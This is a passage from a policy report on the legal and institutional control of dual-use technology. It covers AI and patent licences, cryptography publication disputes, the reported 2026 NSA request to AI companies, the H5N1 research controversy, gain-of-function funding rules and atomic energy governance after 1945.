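Patents generally expire 20 years after the application is filed. An owner who filed in 2014 will lose control of the invention in the mid-2030s, when it may be easier to misuse. Expiry matters less for AI, because copyright lasts much longer than a model is likely to stay useful.

A patent also applies only in the territory where it was granted. The Broad Institute can bind Monsanto by contract wherever the company operates, but it has no patent claim against a laboratory in a country where it holds no patent. A gene drive released there could still spread to neighbouring countries. Treaties extend copyright protection to more countries, but they would not have helped Meta much against the Chinese army.

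The third weakness is that these restrictions depend on the owner to enforce and keep them. Meta did not go beyond calling the military use unauthorised, and a volunteer developer may be unable to afford a lawsuit. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* recognised this problem from the start. Owners can also change their minds without a legislature's approval, as DeepSeek and Google did.

Finally, a licence does not deter someone planning mass harm, because a person prepared to risk life imprisonment will not worry about an infringement suit. A court can stop an attack only if the patent or copyright owner learns of the plan in time. Use restrictions are better suited to preventing accidents and premature commercial use.

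Use restrictions can be valuable because they can bind large firms before any statute exists. Monsanto and Editas had assets to lose and had agreed to specific prohibitions. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* notes that software companies' lawyers routinely review licences before staff may use outside code. A restriction may therefore change a large company's behaviour without a lawsuit.

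Governments can also require or review private licence terms. California's AI Transparency Act requires AI companies' licences to oblige licensees to preserve a system's ability to label its output as AI-generated. A company that learns a licensee has disabled this ability must revoke the licence within 96 hours. A US Commerce Department agency suggested in 2024 that officials could review model licences before developers release the weights. Henderson and Lemley would prefer statutes that ban harmful uses directly, because private terms can also discourage legitimate research and competition. They warn policymakers against taking the terms at face value. When the Commerce Department agency asked about the effects of open models in fields such as health care and criminal justice, Meta cited its acceptable-use policy. Officials who delay legislation because they trust an unenforced policy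 could leave the public less safe.

### Pearce's proposal to void an aggressor's patents

*Leveraging Intellectual Property to Prevent Nuclear War* (Pearce, 2022) proposes a treaty to deter nuclear attacks by letting every other country use an attacking state's patented inventions without paying. The treaty would not penalise companies for making nuclear weapons or states for possessing them. Pearce expects rich patent owners to press their governments not to attack because they would have so much to lose. He points out that the United States opened German-owned patents to American firms during the First World War. In 2022 Russia let its companies use patents from "unfriendly" countries without compensation.

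Pearce measures the deterrent by a payback time, the number of years a country's entire economy would need to replace the value of its lost patents. He calculates it by dividing the total value of the country's patents by its annual gross domestic product. Using a low value of $156,000 per patent, he obtains 1.2 years for Pakistan, 5.4 for India, about 25 for the United States and 40 for France.

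These figures appear to be about a thousand times too high. Pearce says the United States has just over 3 million patents in force. At $156,000 each, they would be worth about $470 billion. American gross domestic product in 2020 was about $21 trillion, so that is roughly eight days of output. Even the $3 trillion valuation that he cites as a check is only about seven weeks of output. Pearce also cites a forecast that sanctions would shrink Russia's economy by 12 percent. That is a larger loss than his low estimate implies for the United States, but Russia continued its war in Ukraine.

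The treaty would work across borders because every country would suspend the patents together, and no owner would need to sue. It would still depend on governments' willingness to act. Pearce expects the UN Security Council to decide when the penalty applies, but its five permanent members all have nuclear weapons and a veto. He accepts that the threat would weaken as open-source technology made patents less valuable. Suspending the patents might even help the aggressor eventually. Pearce cites research that found German innovation rose by 30 percent after the United States opened German patents to its own firms.

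North Korea had no patents in force, so it would lose nothing. Other nuclear states would have more to lose, but the threat of losing patents is unlikely to deter a government willing to risk nuclear retaliation.

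## Government permission to publish: cryptography and pathogen research

A licence can restrict what people do with an invention, but not what they learn by reading about it. Governments have sometimes required scientists to get permission before publishing. The longest disputes have concerned cryptography, the science of making and breaking codes, and experiments that make dangerous viruses spread more easily.

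### How export and secrecy law reach a scientific paper

A scientist who emails a controlled design to a colleague abroad is exporting it, and explaining it to a foreign student in the scientist's own country counts as a "deemed export". A secrecy order can stop a scientist from publishing an invention, but only if the scientist has applied for a patent. Information can be Restricted Data without a secrecy order or a patent application, so in the US government's view the category can include part of a bomb design that a journalist works out from library books.

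Applied literally, export rules would require a licence for much of international science, so governments exempt most of it. The US Commerce Department exempts published information, as well as manuscripts sent to co-authors, editors or reviewers if the author intends to make them public. It also exempts "fundamental research", meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, as long as they have not accepted restrictions for commercial or national security reasons. This exemption still applies if a sponsor briefly delays a paper to check it for trade secrets or patentable inventions, but not if the sponsor can veto publication.

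European Union law exempts from export controls information in the public domain and "basic scientific research", which it defines as work done mainly to acquire new knowledge, without a specific practical aim. A European scientist may therefore lose the research exemption if the work has such an aim, whereas an American scientist can keep the exemption by staying free to publish.

A 1982 review by the US National Academy of Sciences helped to settle the American position. The reviewers concluded that "security through secrecy" would discourage research and weaken American technology enough to harm national security, according to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). By 1985, cryptographers had been arguing with the government about their papers for eight years. That year, President Reagan directed agencies to use classification when they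 needed to restrict fundamental research that they funded.

### The National Security Agency and academic cryptographers

The National Security Agency (NSA) breaks foreign codes and protects the US government's communications. It had little competition in cryptography until the mid-1970s, when Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford University published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets two people who have never met exchange secret messages. At the time, the State Department controlled cryptography and technical data about it as munitions.

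In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional society about to hold a symposium where Hellman's group would speak. He warned that presenting such work could break the arms export rules. Meyer wrote as a member of the society and did not mention his employer, and the NSA later said he had acted on his own. Stanford's lawyer thought the university could defend Hellman but was less confident about his students, so Hellman read out the papers of two of them, Ralph Merkle and Stephen Pohlig, while they stood beside him. The government did not prosecute anyone.

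In May 1978 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised the president's science adviser that the arms export rules were unconstitutional when applied to cryptographers' own ideas. The State Department nevertheless left the rules in place.

The NSA had a stronger legal power over inventors who applied for patents. In April 1978 the patent office imposed secrecy orders on two applications at the agency's request. One covered a cipher device by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee. The other covered the Phasorphone, a cheap voice scrambler for radios that Carl Nicolai and three partners had developed in Seattle. Both men complained to the press, and Davida's chancellor protested to Washington. The government withdrew Davida's order in June and Nicolai's in October. Admiral Bobby Inman, the agency's director, called the Davida order a bureaucratic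 error.

Davida's case shows how patent law and secrecy law can combine against a scientist. If he had just published his work, the agency would have had only the doubtful export rules to rely on. His university's attempt to patent the invention gave the government the power to silence him. In 1980, the House Committee on Government Operations investigated invention secrecy, public cryptography and Restricted Data together.

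Inman first suggested a law that would let the agency review papers before publication, then settled for less. In 1981 a study group that the American Council on Education had convened recommended a voluntary system:

1. A cryptographer sends a draft to the NSA before or while submitting it to a journal.
2. The agency may ask the author to change or withhold it, giving reasons as far as secrecy allows.
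3. An author who disagrees can ask a five-member committee for advice. The NSA's director chooses two members and the president's science adviser chooses three.
4. The author can still publish, whatever the committee advises.

Davida sat on the study group and dissented. He argued that companies and citizens needed good cryptography to protect their data and would not get it if the agency could restrain research. The other members hoped that cooperation would make a censorship law unnecessary.

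The voluntary system worked only as long as everyone with a copy of a paper respected it. In 1989 Xerox, where Merkle then worked, agreed to the NSA's request not to publish his paper on new ciphers. A reviewer had already passed a copy to the programmer John Gilmore, who put it on the internet. *Cryptography and Export Controls*, a law student's note, judged the voluntary system a failure and the arms export rules an invalid restraint on speech. It proposed a narrow form of compulsory review instead. *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), a National Academies panel's report, was more favourable to the voluntary system and recommended that officials consider it in future cases "if and where the appropriate preconditions exist".

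Cryptography met those conditions unusually well at first. Few people worked in the field, most of them knew one another, and a single agency had the expertise to judge their papers. But the agency also broke codes and had an interest in keeping other people's ciphers weak, so authors had reason to doubt its advice. Public research later produced much of the encryption that protects banking and email. A successful ban in 1977 might have preserved some intelligence but left civilian networks much more exposed.

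### Prior restraint in court: a bomb article and computer code

An order that prevents publication, instead of punishing it afterwards, is a "prior restraint". American courts presume such orders are unconstitutional, and the government must show an exceptional danger to obtain one. In 1979 it persuaded a judge that an article on the hydrogen bomb posed such a danger.

Howard Morland, a freelance journalist with little scientific training, worked out the general principle of the hydrogen bomb from public sources and interviews. His magazine, *The Progressive*, refused the Energy Department's request to remove the technical parts of his article. In *United States v. The Progressive*, the government argued that those parts were Restricted Data even though Morland had never seen a secret document. Judge Robert Warren blocked publication in March 1979. He reasoned that wrongly limiting the press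 would do less harm than wrongly allowing an article that could contribute to nuclear annihilation.

The order lasted about six months. In September a Wisconsin newspaper published a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who had independently reached similar conclusions. The government dropped the case the next day, and the magazine then printed the article. No appeals court ruled on whether the government can claim as secret the information that a private person has worked out alone, so the question remains open.

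Any reduction in danger was probably small. Five countries already had hydrogen bombs, and a state that wanted one would first have needed a working fission bomb and a supply of nuclear material. The lawsuit also drew attention to the article and helped readers judge which parts were right.

The arms export rules still covered cryptography in the 1990s, when officials began treating printed and electronic text differently. In 1994 the State Department let Philip Karn, an engineer, export a textbook containing encryption programs but refused to let him export the same programs on a disk. Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, had already asked the department whether he could publish a cipher called Snuffle. Snuffle turned a hash function, a kind of program the rules did not control, into a method of encryption. Officials told him he needed a licence for the code, the instructions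 and even his academic paper. They withdrew the claim about the paper only after he sued in 1995.

In 1996 a federal judge ruled that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is speech. Later that year the judge ruled that the licensing scheme was unconstitutional. In May 1999 a federal appeals court agreed by two votes to one. The majority objected mainly to the procedure. Officials had to decide an application or refer it to the president within 90 days, but no deadline applied after a referral. Applicants also had no right to have a judge review a refusal. Bernstein's victory did not become a lasting precedent because the appeals court withdrew the opinion when it decided to rehear the case.

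Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, won a narrower ruling that still stands. He wanted to post encryption programs online for his course on computers and the law. The Commerce Department told him that he could export the relevant chapter of his textbook in print but needed a licence for most of the programs. In *Junger v. Daley*, decided in April 2000, another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court left the export rules in place and accepted that the government may regulate code for what it does if the public interest is strong enough. Lawyers now argue over whether similar reasoning applies to AI model weights.

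The government relaxed the rules while these cases were in progress. President Clinton moved civilian encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department in 1996. The new rules exempted printed code but not electronic code, and companies often still had to weaken the encryption they sold abroad. In January 2000 the department allowed anyone to publish encryption source code on the internet after sending officials a copy or the web address. Bernstein and Junger contributed to that change, as did software companies that were losing foreign sales.

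### The reported request to AI companies in 2026

Twenty-six years later the dispute returned, with AI systems doing some of the research. The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic several weeks earlier to stop their cryptography research and to limit any later work to a small team coordinating with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). A similar account added that officials feared China might steal the work, but its author could not establish whether every company had complied (VandeHei, 2026, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*). By 8 December the NSA was disputing the reports (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

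The companies did not announce a pause. In their joint statement of 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said they had reported these to the government promptly and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They also described what they were doing about the findings:

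- They had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models.
- They would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.
- They were adding safeguards so that their commercial and internal models would not help develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.
- They planned to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography, newer encryption based on different mathematics, in the first half of 2027.

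The companies argued that defenders need time to replace weak systems and that American laboratories are not the only ones doing this research. OpenAI had already imposed some limits on itself. Faisal cites a report that Mark Chen, its chief research officer, told staff in mid-November to stop using the company's AI on mathematical problems whose solutions could break cryptography.

Anthropic had handled another discovery differently, publishing papers on 30 November about a theoretical quantum attack against the mathematics behind two of the new post-quantum standards. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) reports that no existing computer could carry out the attack, and that the NSA has not announced any plan to abandon the affected standard it intends to use. Publishing a remote threat lets other cryptographers check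 it, while publishing a practical attack on systems in use could help criminals before anyone has replaced those systems. Keeping a practical attack secret is most useful if the secrecy is temporary and people use the time to upgrade. Secrecy also has a drawback: Johnson describes alarming rumours that spread because neither the companies nor the government would say which standards were affected.

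The request, if the NSA made it, most resembles the voluntary review of 1981. It would be much broader, because it would cover the research as well as the paper. It might also be easier to enforce informally, since a few companies control the most capable models and already depend on the government's goodwill. A court would have nothing to review, because a request is not an order. Because the companies keep their methods secret, the exemption for published information does not cover those methods, and sharing them with a foreign employee could count as a deemed export.

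### The H5N1 ferret experiments

H5N1 bird flu rarely infects people, but it has killed about half of those with confirmed infections. In 2011 two teams funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) asked whether it could evolve to spread between mammals through the air. Ron Fouchier's team at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam altered the virus and passed it from ferret to ferret until it could infect animals in neighbouring cages. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin-Madison combined an altered H5 gene with genes from the 2009 pandemic flu virus, producing a virus that also spread between ferrets but did not kill them.

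The teams submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*, and the US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review them. In December 2011 the board recommended publishing the general findings without the details that would let someone repeat the work. It had no power to enforce this, but the journals agreed to wait while officials looked for a way to share the details with scientists who needed them. In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a 60-day pause in such experiments and later extended it to a year.

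Export law made it harder to publish only part of the work. The full papers would have been exempt once public, but American and Dutch officials might have needed licences to send a secret appendix to public health laboratories abroad, including those in countries where H5N1 was circulating.

The board changed its advice on 30 March 2012 after reading revised manuscripts and hearing new evidence. Fouchier's revision made clearer that ferrets infected through the air had not died, and officials argued that knowing the mutations would help laboratories monitor wild viruses. The members voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for full publication of Fouchier's. Michael Osterholm, one of the six, complained that officials had arranged the meeting to produce that result. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May.

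The Dutch government told Fouchier that sending the revised manuscript to *Science* would be an export under EU dual-use rules. He could have gone to prison for sending it without a licence. He applied under protest, officials granted the licence within days, on 27 April, and *Science* published the paper in June.

Erasmus went to court to establish that Fouchier had never needed the licence. In September 2013 a Dutch district court ruled for the government. The judges read the exemption for basic research narrowly and held that Fouchier's aim was practical because he wanted to find out which changes would make the virus airborne. They also decided that citing published methods did not put the paper in the public domain, since the team had chosen and combined those methods in a new way. In July 2015 an appeals court set the ruling aside without deciding who was right. It held that Erasmus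 had no remaining interest in the case because it had received its licence.

The district court's reasoning would have worried many European biologists, since research on dangerous pathogens nearly always has a practical purpose. Officials approved every detail after the American board had recommended publication, so the licence did not reduce anyone's access to the results.

### Biosafety rules and the MERS dispute

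Both teams had to satisfy safety rules long before they wrote their papers. Dutch authorities had licensed Fouchier's work with genetically modified viruses in a high-containment laboratory. Kawaoka needed approval from his university's biosafety committee, which worked under the NIH's guidelines. NIH's *Table of Changes* (2026) explains that these guidelines are a condition of funding. They require institutions to report significant accidents within 30 days, and possible exposures in high-containment laboratories immediately.

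A biosafety committee assesses whether the laboratory can contain the virus and protect its staff. It need not consider whether a paper about the virus would help someone else make it, so the experiments could comply with the safety rules and still cause an international argument once the results were ready for publication. The guidelines also leave a gap in laboratory safety, because they cover recombinant and synthetic genetic material but not research on natural pathogens. In August 2026 the NIH proposed extending them to natural agents that cause human disease.

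Fouchier's laboratory was soon in another dispute, over ownership. In 2012 Ali Mohamed Zaki, a virologist at a hospital in Jeddah, sent the laboratory a sample from a patient with an unknown illness. The team identified the virus now called MERS and applied for patents covering its genetic sequence and uses such as diagnostic tests. It supplied samples to other laboratories under material-transfer agreements, which are contracts that set conditions on using a sample and passing it on.

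Saudi Arabia's deputy health minister, Ziad Memish, complained in 2013 that the patent claims and contracts were delaying the response to the disease. Margaret Chan, head of the World Health Organization, told health ministers that intellectual property must not stand in the way of protecting people. Erasmus replied that it was sending the virus free of charge to laboratories that could handle it safely and was restricting only commercial use.

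The evidence that the patents caused a serious delay is weak. The team had made the genetic sequence public, and German researchers published a test in September 2012, within weeks of the virus's discovery. A pending patent application also gives its owner no right to stop others from using the invention. The transfer agreements could have been a greater obstacle, because some research requires the virus itself and a laboratory has to accept the supplier's terms to get it. But they also allowed Erasmus to check that recipients had adequate containment. The patent claims had no such safety benefit, and they may have made governments less willing to share samples in later outbreaks.

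### US funding conditions since May 2025

The United States has relied increasingly on funding conditions to control pathogen research. It stopped paying for certain experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS in October 2014 and replaced the pause with case-by-case review in 2017. A broader oversight policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*.

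The White House order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) directed agencies to suspend funding for domestic "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that could have serious consequences for society by making a pathogen more harmful, more transmissible or harder to treat. It also directed them to end funding for such work in China, other countries of concern and countries with inadequate oversight. Officials had 120 days to write a new policy.

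In June, NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) gave institutions 12 days to search their projects for research that met the definition, and said the agency would not accept requests for exceptions. By late July, NIH had suspended more than 40 awards, at least 22 of them for tuberculosis research, according to Treatment Action Group (2025), an advocacy organisation. A letter from NIH's deputy director listed another 172 for possible suspension. He had reportedly added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies that the agency's reviewers considered safe.

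Treatment Action Group opposed the suspensions, so its description of the research may be favourable, but it gives good reasons to doubt the choice of projects. Many of them examined how tuberculosis already resists drugs, and some tried to weaken the bacterium. Such work is a much less plausible source of a pandemic than a bird flu virus that spreads between mammals.

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibits all federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. It is dated 20 July, more than ten months after it was due. Scientists must state in writing whether a proposal meets or might meet the definition of such research. If it might, their institution assesses the risks, and a new federal review body advises the funding agency. The body should normally finish within 90 days, or 30 in urgent cases. Violators can lose their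 current funding and become ineligible for more for up to five years.

Under the policy, a scientist's plan for reducing risks can include limits on transferring technology and intellectual property, and a commitment to warn journals before submitting a manuscript. The policy advises editors to consider stricter review for such papers but does not require it. It prohibits purely computational research only if a foreign entity of concern is involved. The ban also excludes privately funded work at institutions that receive no federal money, although officials are considering further rules.

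The American Society for Microbiology objected that the broad definitions would impede the response to outbreaks. Its strategy chief, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the government should invest in safe facilities and training instead (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). The ban would almost certainly have covered both ferret experiments, which were designed to make a virus more transmissible. Supporters want the policy to stop such work, while opponents object to losing information about which wild viruses to watch.

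### Voluntary review, licences and funding conditions compared

| Control | What it stopped | Speed | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary review of cryptography papers, from 1981 | Only what authors agreed to withhold | No binding deadline | Advisory committee; the author could publish anyway |
| Biosecurity board's advice on H5N1, 2011–2012 | No paper permanently; publication waited for months | Just over three months from the first advice to the reversal | No formal appeal, but the board reconsidered |
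| US export licence for encryption code, 1990s | Online publication by people unwilling to risk prosecution | 90 days, with no limit after referral to the president | No judicial review of a refusal; constitutional lawsuits took years |
| Dutch export licence for H5N1, 2012 | Nothing | Days | Courts, which left the main question undecided after three years |
| US funding conditions, from 2025 | More than 40 awards by July 2025, and future federally funded work | Immediate suspension; later a 90-day target for reviews | NIH refused requests for exceptions; the 2026 policy contains no appeal procedure |

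Scientists who lose federal funding can still try to sue, although the executive order gives them no enforceable rights. In August 2025, in an emergency ruling on other NIH grants, the Supreme Court indicated that lawsuits over terminated grants probably belong in a specialised court that hears money claims against the government.

Funding conditions have a large advantage in preventing catastrophe because they can stop an experiment before the virus exists, which removes both the risk of an accident and the risk from publication. Requiring a licence for the finished paper removes neither, since the laboratory already has the virus and several people know how to make it. But the 2025 suspensions were fast partly because the government skipped the review and appeal that might have separated tuberculosis treatment research from more dangerous work. The government could let researchers appeal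 and still keep the power to suspend an experiment until the appeal is decided.

Grant conditions also affect only people who need the money. A university with hundreds of federal grants will usually comply to protect all of them, but a private company or foreign laboratory may have no grant to lose. The government could not have stopped OpenAI's or Anthropic's cryptography research by withholding a grant, which may help explain why officials reportedly made a request instead.

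## One authority for ownership, trade and safety: atomic energy after 1945

A body that owns a dangerous material has more control over laboratories than one that only funds them, because it can refuse to supply the material. It can also decide which countries receive the technology and how safely people must handle it. In 1946, American officials proposed an international body with these powers over atomic energy, and Congress created a national one.

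### The Acheson–Lilienthal Report

In January 1946 the US secretary of state asked a committee under Dean Acheson, his deputy, to study the international control of atomic energy. The committee appointed five consultants: the physicist Robert Oppenheimer; David Lilienthal, who ran the government's Tennessee Valley Authority; and executives from Monsanto, General Electric and New Jersey Bell Telephone. They started by designing an inspection system but gave up on it. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) sets out their reasons.

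If a treaty banned bombs but let each country run its own nuclear plants, inspectors would have to judge motives, because most of the work is the same for peaceful and military purposes. The consultants cited an estimate that one gaseous diffusion plant, which enriches uranium, would need 300 inspectors. They would have to check people as well as meters, keep track of scientists and perhaps students, and pry into industrial secrets. Few good engineers would want the job. Inspectors who did no research of their own would also fall behind, and could hardly search for a factory that used a principle they didn't know. Worst of all, a country that suspected its neighbour of cheating would have a reason to start its own secret programme.

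The consultants therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. It would own and run every activity that they classed as dangerous:

- mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium
- enriching uranium
- operating reactors that make plutonium, and the plants that extract it
- research on atomic explosives

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report classed activities as "dangerous" if they were useful for making a bomb, regardless of the risk of accidents. Countries and companies could still use radioactive tracers and small research reactors. Later they could run power reactors on "denatured" fuel, which contained an added substance that made the fuel unusable in a bomb until someone removed the substance. The Authority would approve the designs and lease out the fuel. It would also generate about half of all atomic power itself, as a by-product of making fuel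 for everyone else.

Ownership was supposed to make cheating easier to detect. If only the Authority may mine uranium, any other uranium mine is a violation, and inspectors don't have to trace its ore as they would if countries could mine for peaceful purposes. The leases would give the Authority's engineers a right to enter the reactors, and for other suspicious sites it might ask an international court to request access. Because the Authority would also build the plants, it could choose ore deposits and processes that were easy to audit.

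A host country could still seize the plants on its territory, and the consultants admitted that a UN guard would be little more than a token. They proposed spreading the plants among countries, so that if one country seized its plants, the others would still have their own. The plan's safety therefore relied on several countries being able to make bombs soon after the system collapsed.

Denaturing was the weakest technical point. Public questions about it led General Groves to convene a conference of Manhattan Project scientists within two weeks of publication, according to the State Department's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946). An operator can denature uranium by diluting it with its common isotope, but a country with an enrichment plant can reverse the dilution. No reliable method exists for plutonium. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, state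 that denaturing is not technically possible, which is too strong for uranium. Without denaturing, many of the power reactors that the consultants wanted to leave in national hands would have been classed as dangerous.

### The Baruch Plan and the Soviet refusal

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch said he would not be a "messenger boy" for the earlier report. In his speech of 14 June 1946, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he kept the Authority but offered "managerial control or ownership" of dangerous activities and left the arrangements for mines open. Zaidi and Dafoe interpret this as handing mining and refining to private companies.

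Baruch also demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violations and insisted that no country should be able to veto this punishment in the Security Council. He warned that a country seizing one of the Authority's plants might build a bomb within 12 months. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after the whole system was working.

Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the reverse order, with countries first banning atomic weapons and then destroying them within three months. Each government would punish its own violators, and the veto would stay. In March 1947 he told the Security Council that unlimited control by an international authority would mean unlimited interference in a country's internal affairs, according to Papers Past's *Russia Wants Atomic Bombs All Destroyed*.

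The Soviet objections had some force. Baruch wanted an early survey of the world's uranium, which would have shown the United States where Soviet mines were while it still kept its bombs. Henry Wallace, Truman's own secretary of commerce, complained that the Soviet Union had only two cards, its uranium resources and the state of its research, and that the plan required it to show both first. Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, expected the United States to control the Authority in practice.

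The UN commission approved Baruch's proposals at the end of December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet veto in the Security Council prevented their adoption. Talks continued until November 1949, by which time the Soviet Union had tested a bomb.

Zaidi and Dafoe think that several causes would each have been enough to produce the failure. Any sequence of steps favoured one side, because only one side had the bomb. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have exposed Soviet sites to attack. Many American officials expected their monopoly to last for years and thought it useful. Baruch spent his effort on the veto, although a veto could not have stopped other countries from going to war over a violation. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have helped, and see a chance of success only in a very different history,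 such as one in which Stalin died in 1945.

Soviet documents support them on the main point. Stalin had launched a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, and the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes him and his foreign minister carefully editing their UN proposals but probably neither expecting nor wanting an agreement. Skobel'tsyn had warned that the Soviet Union looked weak because it seemed to oppose all verification, and Stalin soon began to endorse "strict international control" in public. In *The Baruch Plan*, a study for Congress, Wu (1972) also faults the Americans for relying too much on a technical scheme and paying too little attention to Soviet needs. The episode shows how hard it was to agree on an Authority, but very little about how one would have performed, since no country ever tried it.

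### The US Atomic Energy Commission

Inside the United States, Congress created something close to the Authority. The Atomic Energy Commission took over the Manhattan Project's plants on 1 January 1947, with Lilienthal as its first chairman. Its five civilian commissioners held almost every power that a government could have over the technology:

- They owned all the country's fissionable material and the plants that made it, which contractors ran. After Congress let companies build reactors in 1954, the companies still had to lease their fuel until a 1964 law allowed private ownership.
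- They decided which information stayed Restricted Data and who could see it.
- They licensed exports of reactors and nuclear material. From 1954 they also supplied enriched uranium to countries that had signed cooperation agreements with the United States.
- They paid for reactor research and helped electricity companies build the first nuclear power stations.
- They judged whether those power stations were safe.

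The Commission also made nuclear weapons. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the number of bombs rose from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959. Giving one agency control kept nuclear material out of private hands, but the agency's first duty was to produce more of it.

A single authority also left gaps. The Commission was the only lawful buyer of American uranium for more than two decades, yet it maintained that its legal powers began only when the ore left the ground, and it left mine ventilation to the states. Hundreds of miners died of lung cancer after breathing radon and its decay products.

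Promotion began to affect reactor safety early. In 1956 a group of companies wanted to build the Enrico Fermi reactor, an experimental fast reactor, near Detroit. The Commission's own safety advisers reported that nobody yet knew enough to be sure it could run there without endangering the public. The Commission at first kept their report from the public, and it allowed construction on condition that the group answer the safety questions before starting the reactor. The Supreme Court upheld this approach in 1961. But by the time the Commission had to make a final decision on such questions, a company would have spent tens of millions of dollars on its plant, and an agency that wanted the industry to grow would have found it very hard to refuse. The Fermi reactor partly melted in 1966, without harming anyone.

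### The emergency cooling hearings

The conflict became public over a more common kind of reactor, the water-cooled reactor. If a large pipe breaks in one, the cooling water escapes as steam. The chain reaction stops, but radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel, which can melt within minutes or hours unless an emergency system floods it with water. By the late 1960s power stations had become so large that engineers could no longer count on the outer building to hold melted fuel. Safety therefore depended on the emergency system, which nobody had tested at full size.

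In late 1970 and early 1971, engineers in Idaho tested emergency cooling on a small model reactor, and most of the water flowed out through the break without cooling the core. The Commission responded in June 1971 with interim rules that required companies to show by calculation that the metal tubes around the fuel would stay below 2,300 degrees Fahrenheit. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, challenged the calculations, and the Commission agreed to hold a public hearing.

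The hearing opened in January 1972 and lasted about a year and a half, filling more than 20,000 pages. The most damaging witnesses were researchers from the Commission's own Oak Ridge laboratory, who testified under cross-examination that they lacked confidence in the interim rules. The hearing also drew attention to the fact that the same division developed the fast breeder reactor, the Commission's favourite project, and paid for experiments on the safety of ordinary reactors. Its director, Milton Shaw, regarded ordinary reactors as a mature technology and had put the money and staff into the breeder.

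In 1973 a new chairman, Dixy Lee Ray, took safety research away from Shaw's division, and Shaw left. In December the Commission lowered the limit to 2,200 degrees and tightened the rules for calculating it.

The emergency systems probably worked better than the critics feared. Starting in 1978, researchers in Idaho simulated pipe breaks in a small working reactor, and the fuel stayed cooler than the official formulas had predicted. But the Commission had licensed dozens of large reactors without this evidence and had neglected the experiments that could have provided it. The public learned of its experts' doubts only because outsiders forced a hearing.

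### What the 1974 split separated

Congress abolished the Commission in October 1974, partly because of this conflict of interest and partly because the oil crisis had created demand for a broader energy agency. From January 1975 the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed civilian reactors, materials and nuclear exports. The Energy Research and Development Administration took over the laboratories, enrichment plants, weapons factories and secrets, and became part of the Energy Department in 1977.

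A presidential commission on the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, found that some of the old promotional attitude still influenced the Nuclear Regulatory Commission after the split. The regulator's outlook also became narrower, which showed later when it refused to assess whether a new enrichment process would help nuclear weapons to spread.

The owner of the weapons factories continued to judge their safety. In 1989 federal agents raided Rocky Flats, a Colorado plant that made plutonium parts for bombs, and the contractor later pleaded guilty to environmental crimes. Cleaning up the weapons sites is taking many decades and will cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Secrecy and the pressure of the arms race contributed to the damage along with self-regulation, but civilian plants with an outside regulator left nothing comparable.

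### The International Atomic Energy Agency

The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, has fewer powers than the 1946 Authority would have had. It helps countries use nuclear technology in medicine, farming and power generation, and it inspects their nuclear material to check that none goes into weapons. According to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), the agency's 178 member states elect 22 of the 35 governments on its board, and the other 13 seats go to countries with advanced nuclear technology. If the board concludes that a country has broken its obligations, it can refer the matter to the UN Security Council, but the agency cannot impose penalties itself.

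The International Atomic Energy Agency's role in reactor safety is weaker still. It writes standards and sends expert teams to countries that invite them, but its standards bind only its own operations and the projects it assists. National regulators issue the licences. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, which the agency administers, requires the countries that join it to keep their regulators effectively separate from any organization that promotes nuclear power. Japan joined the convention, but until after the Fukushima accident of 2011 it kept its safety agency inside the ministry that promoted the industry.

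| Body | Owns nuclear material | Checks for diversion to weapons | Licenses reactor safety | Promotes nuclear energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Development Authority, proposed 1946 | Yes | Yes | Approves designs, mainly to prevent weapons use | Yes |
| US Atomic Energy Commission, 1947–1975 | Yes, with private ownership allowed from 1964 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, from 1975 | No | Yes, at sites it licenses | Yes | No |
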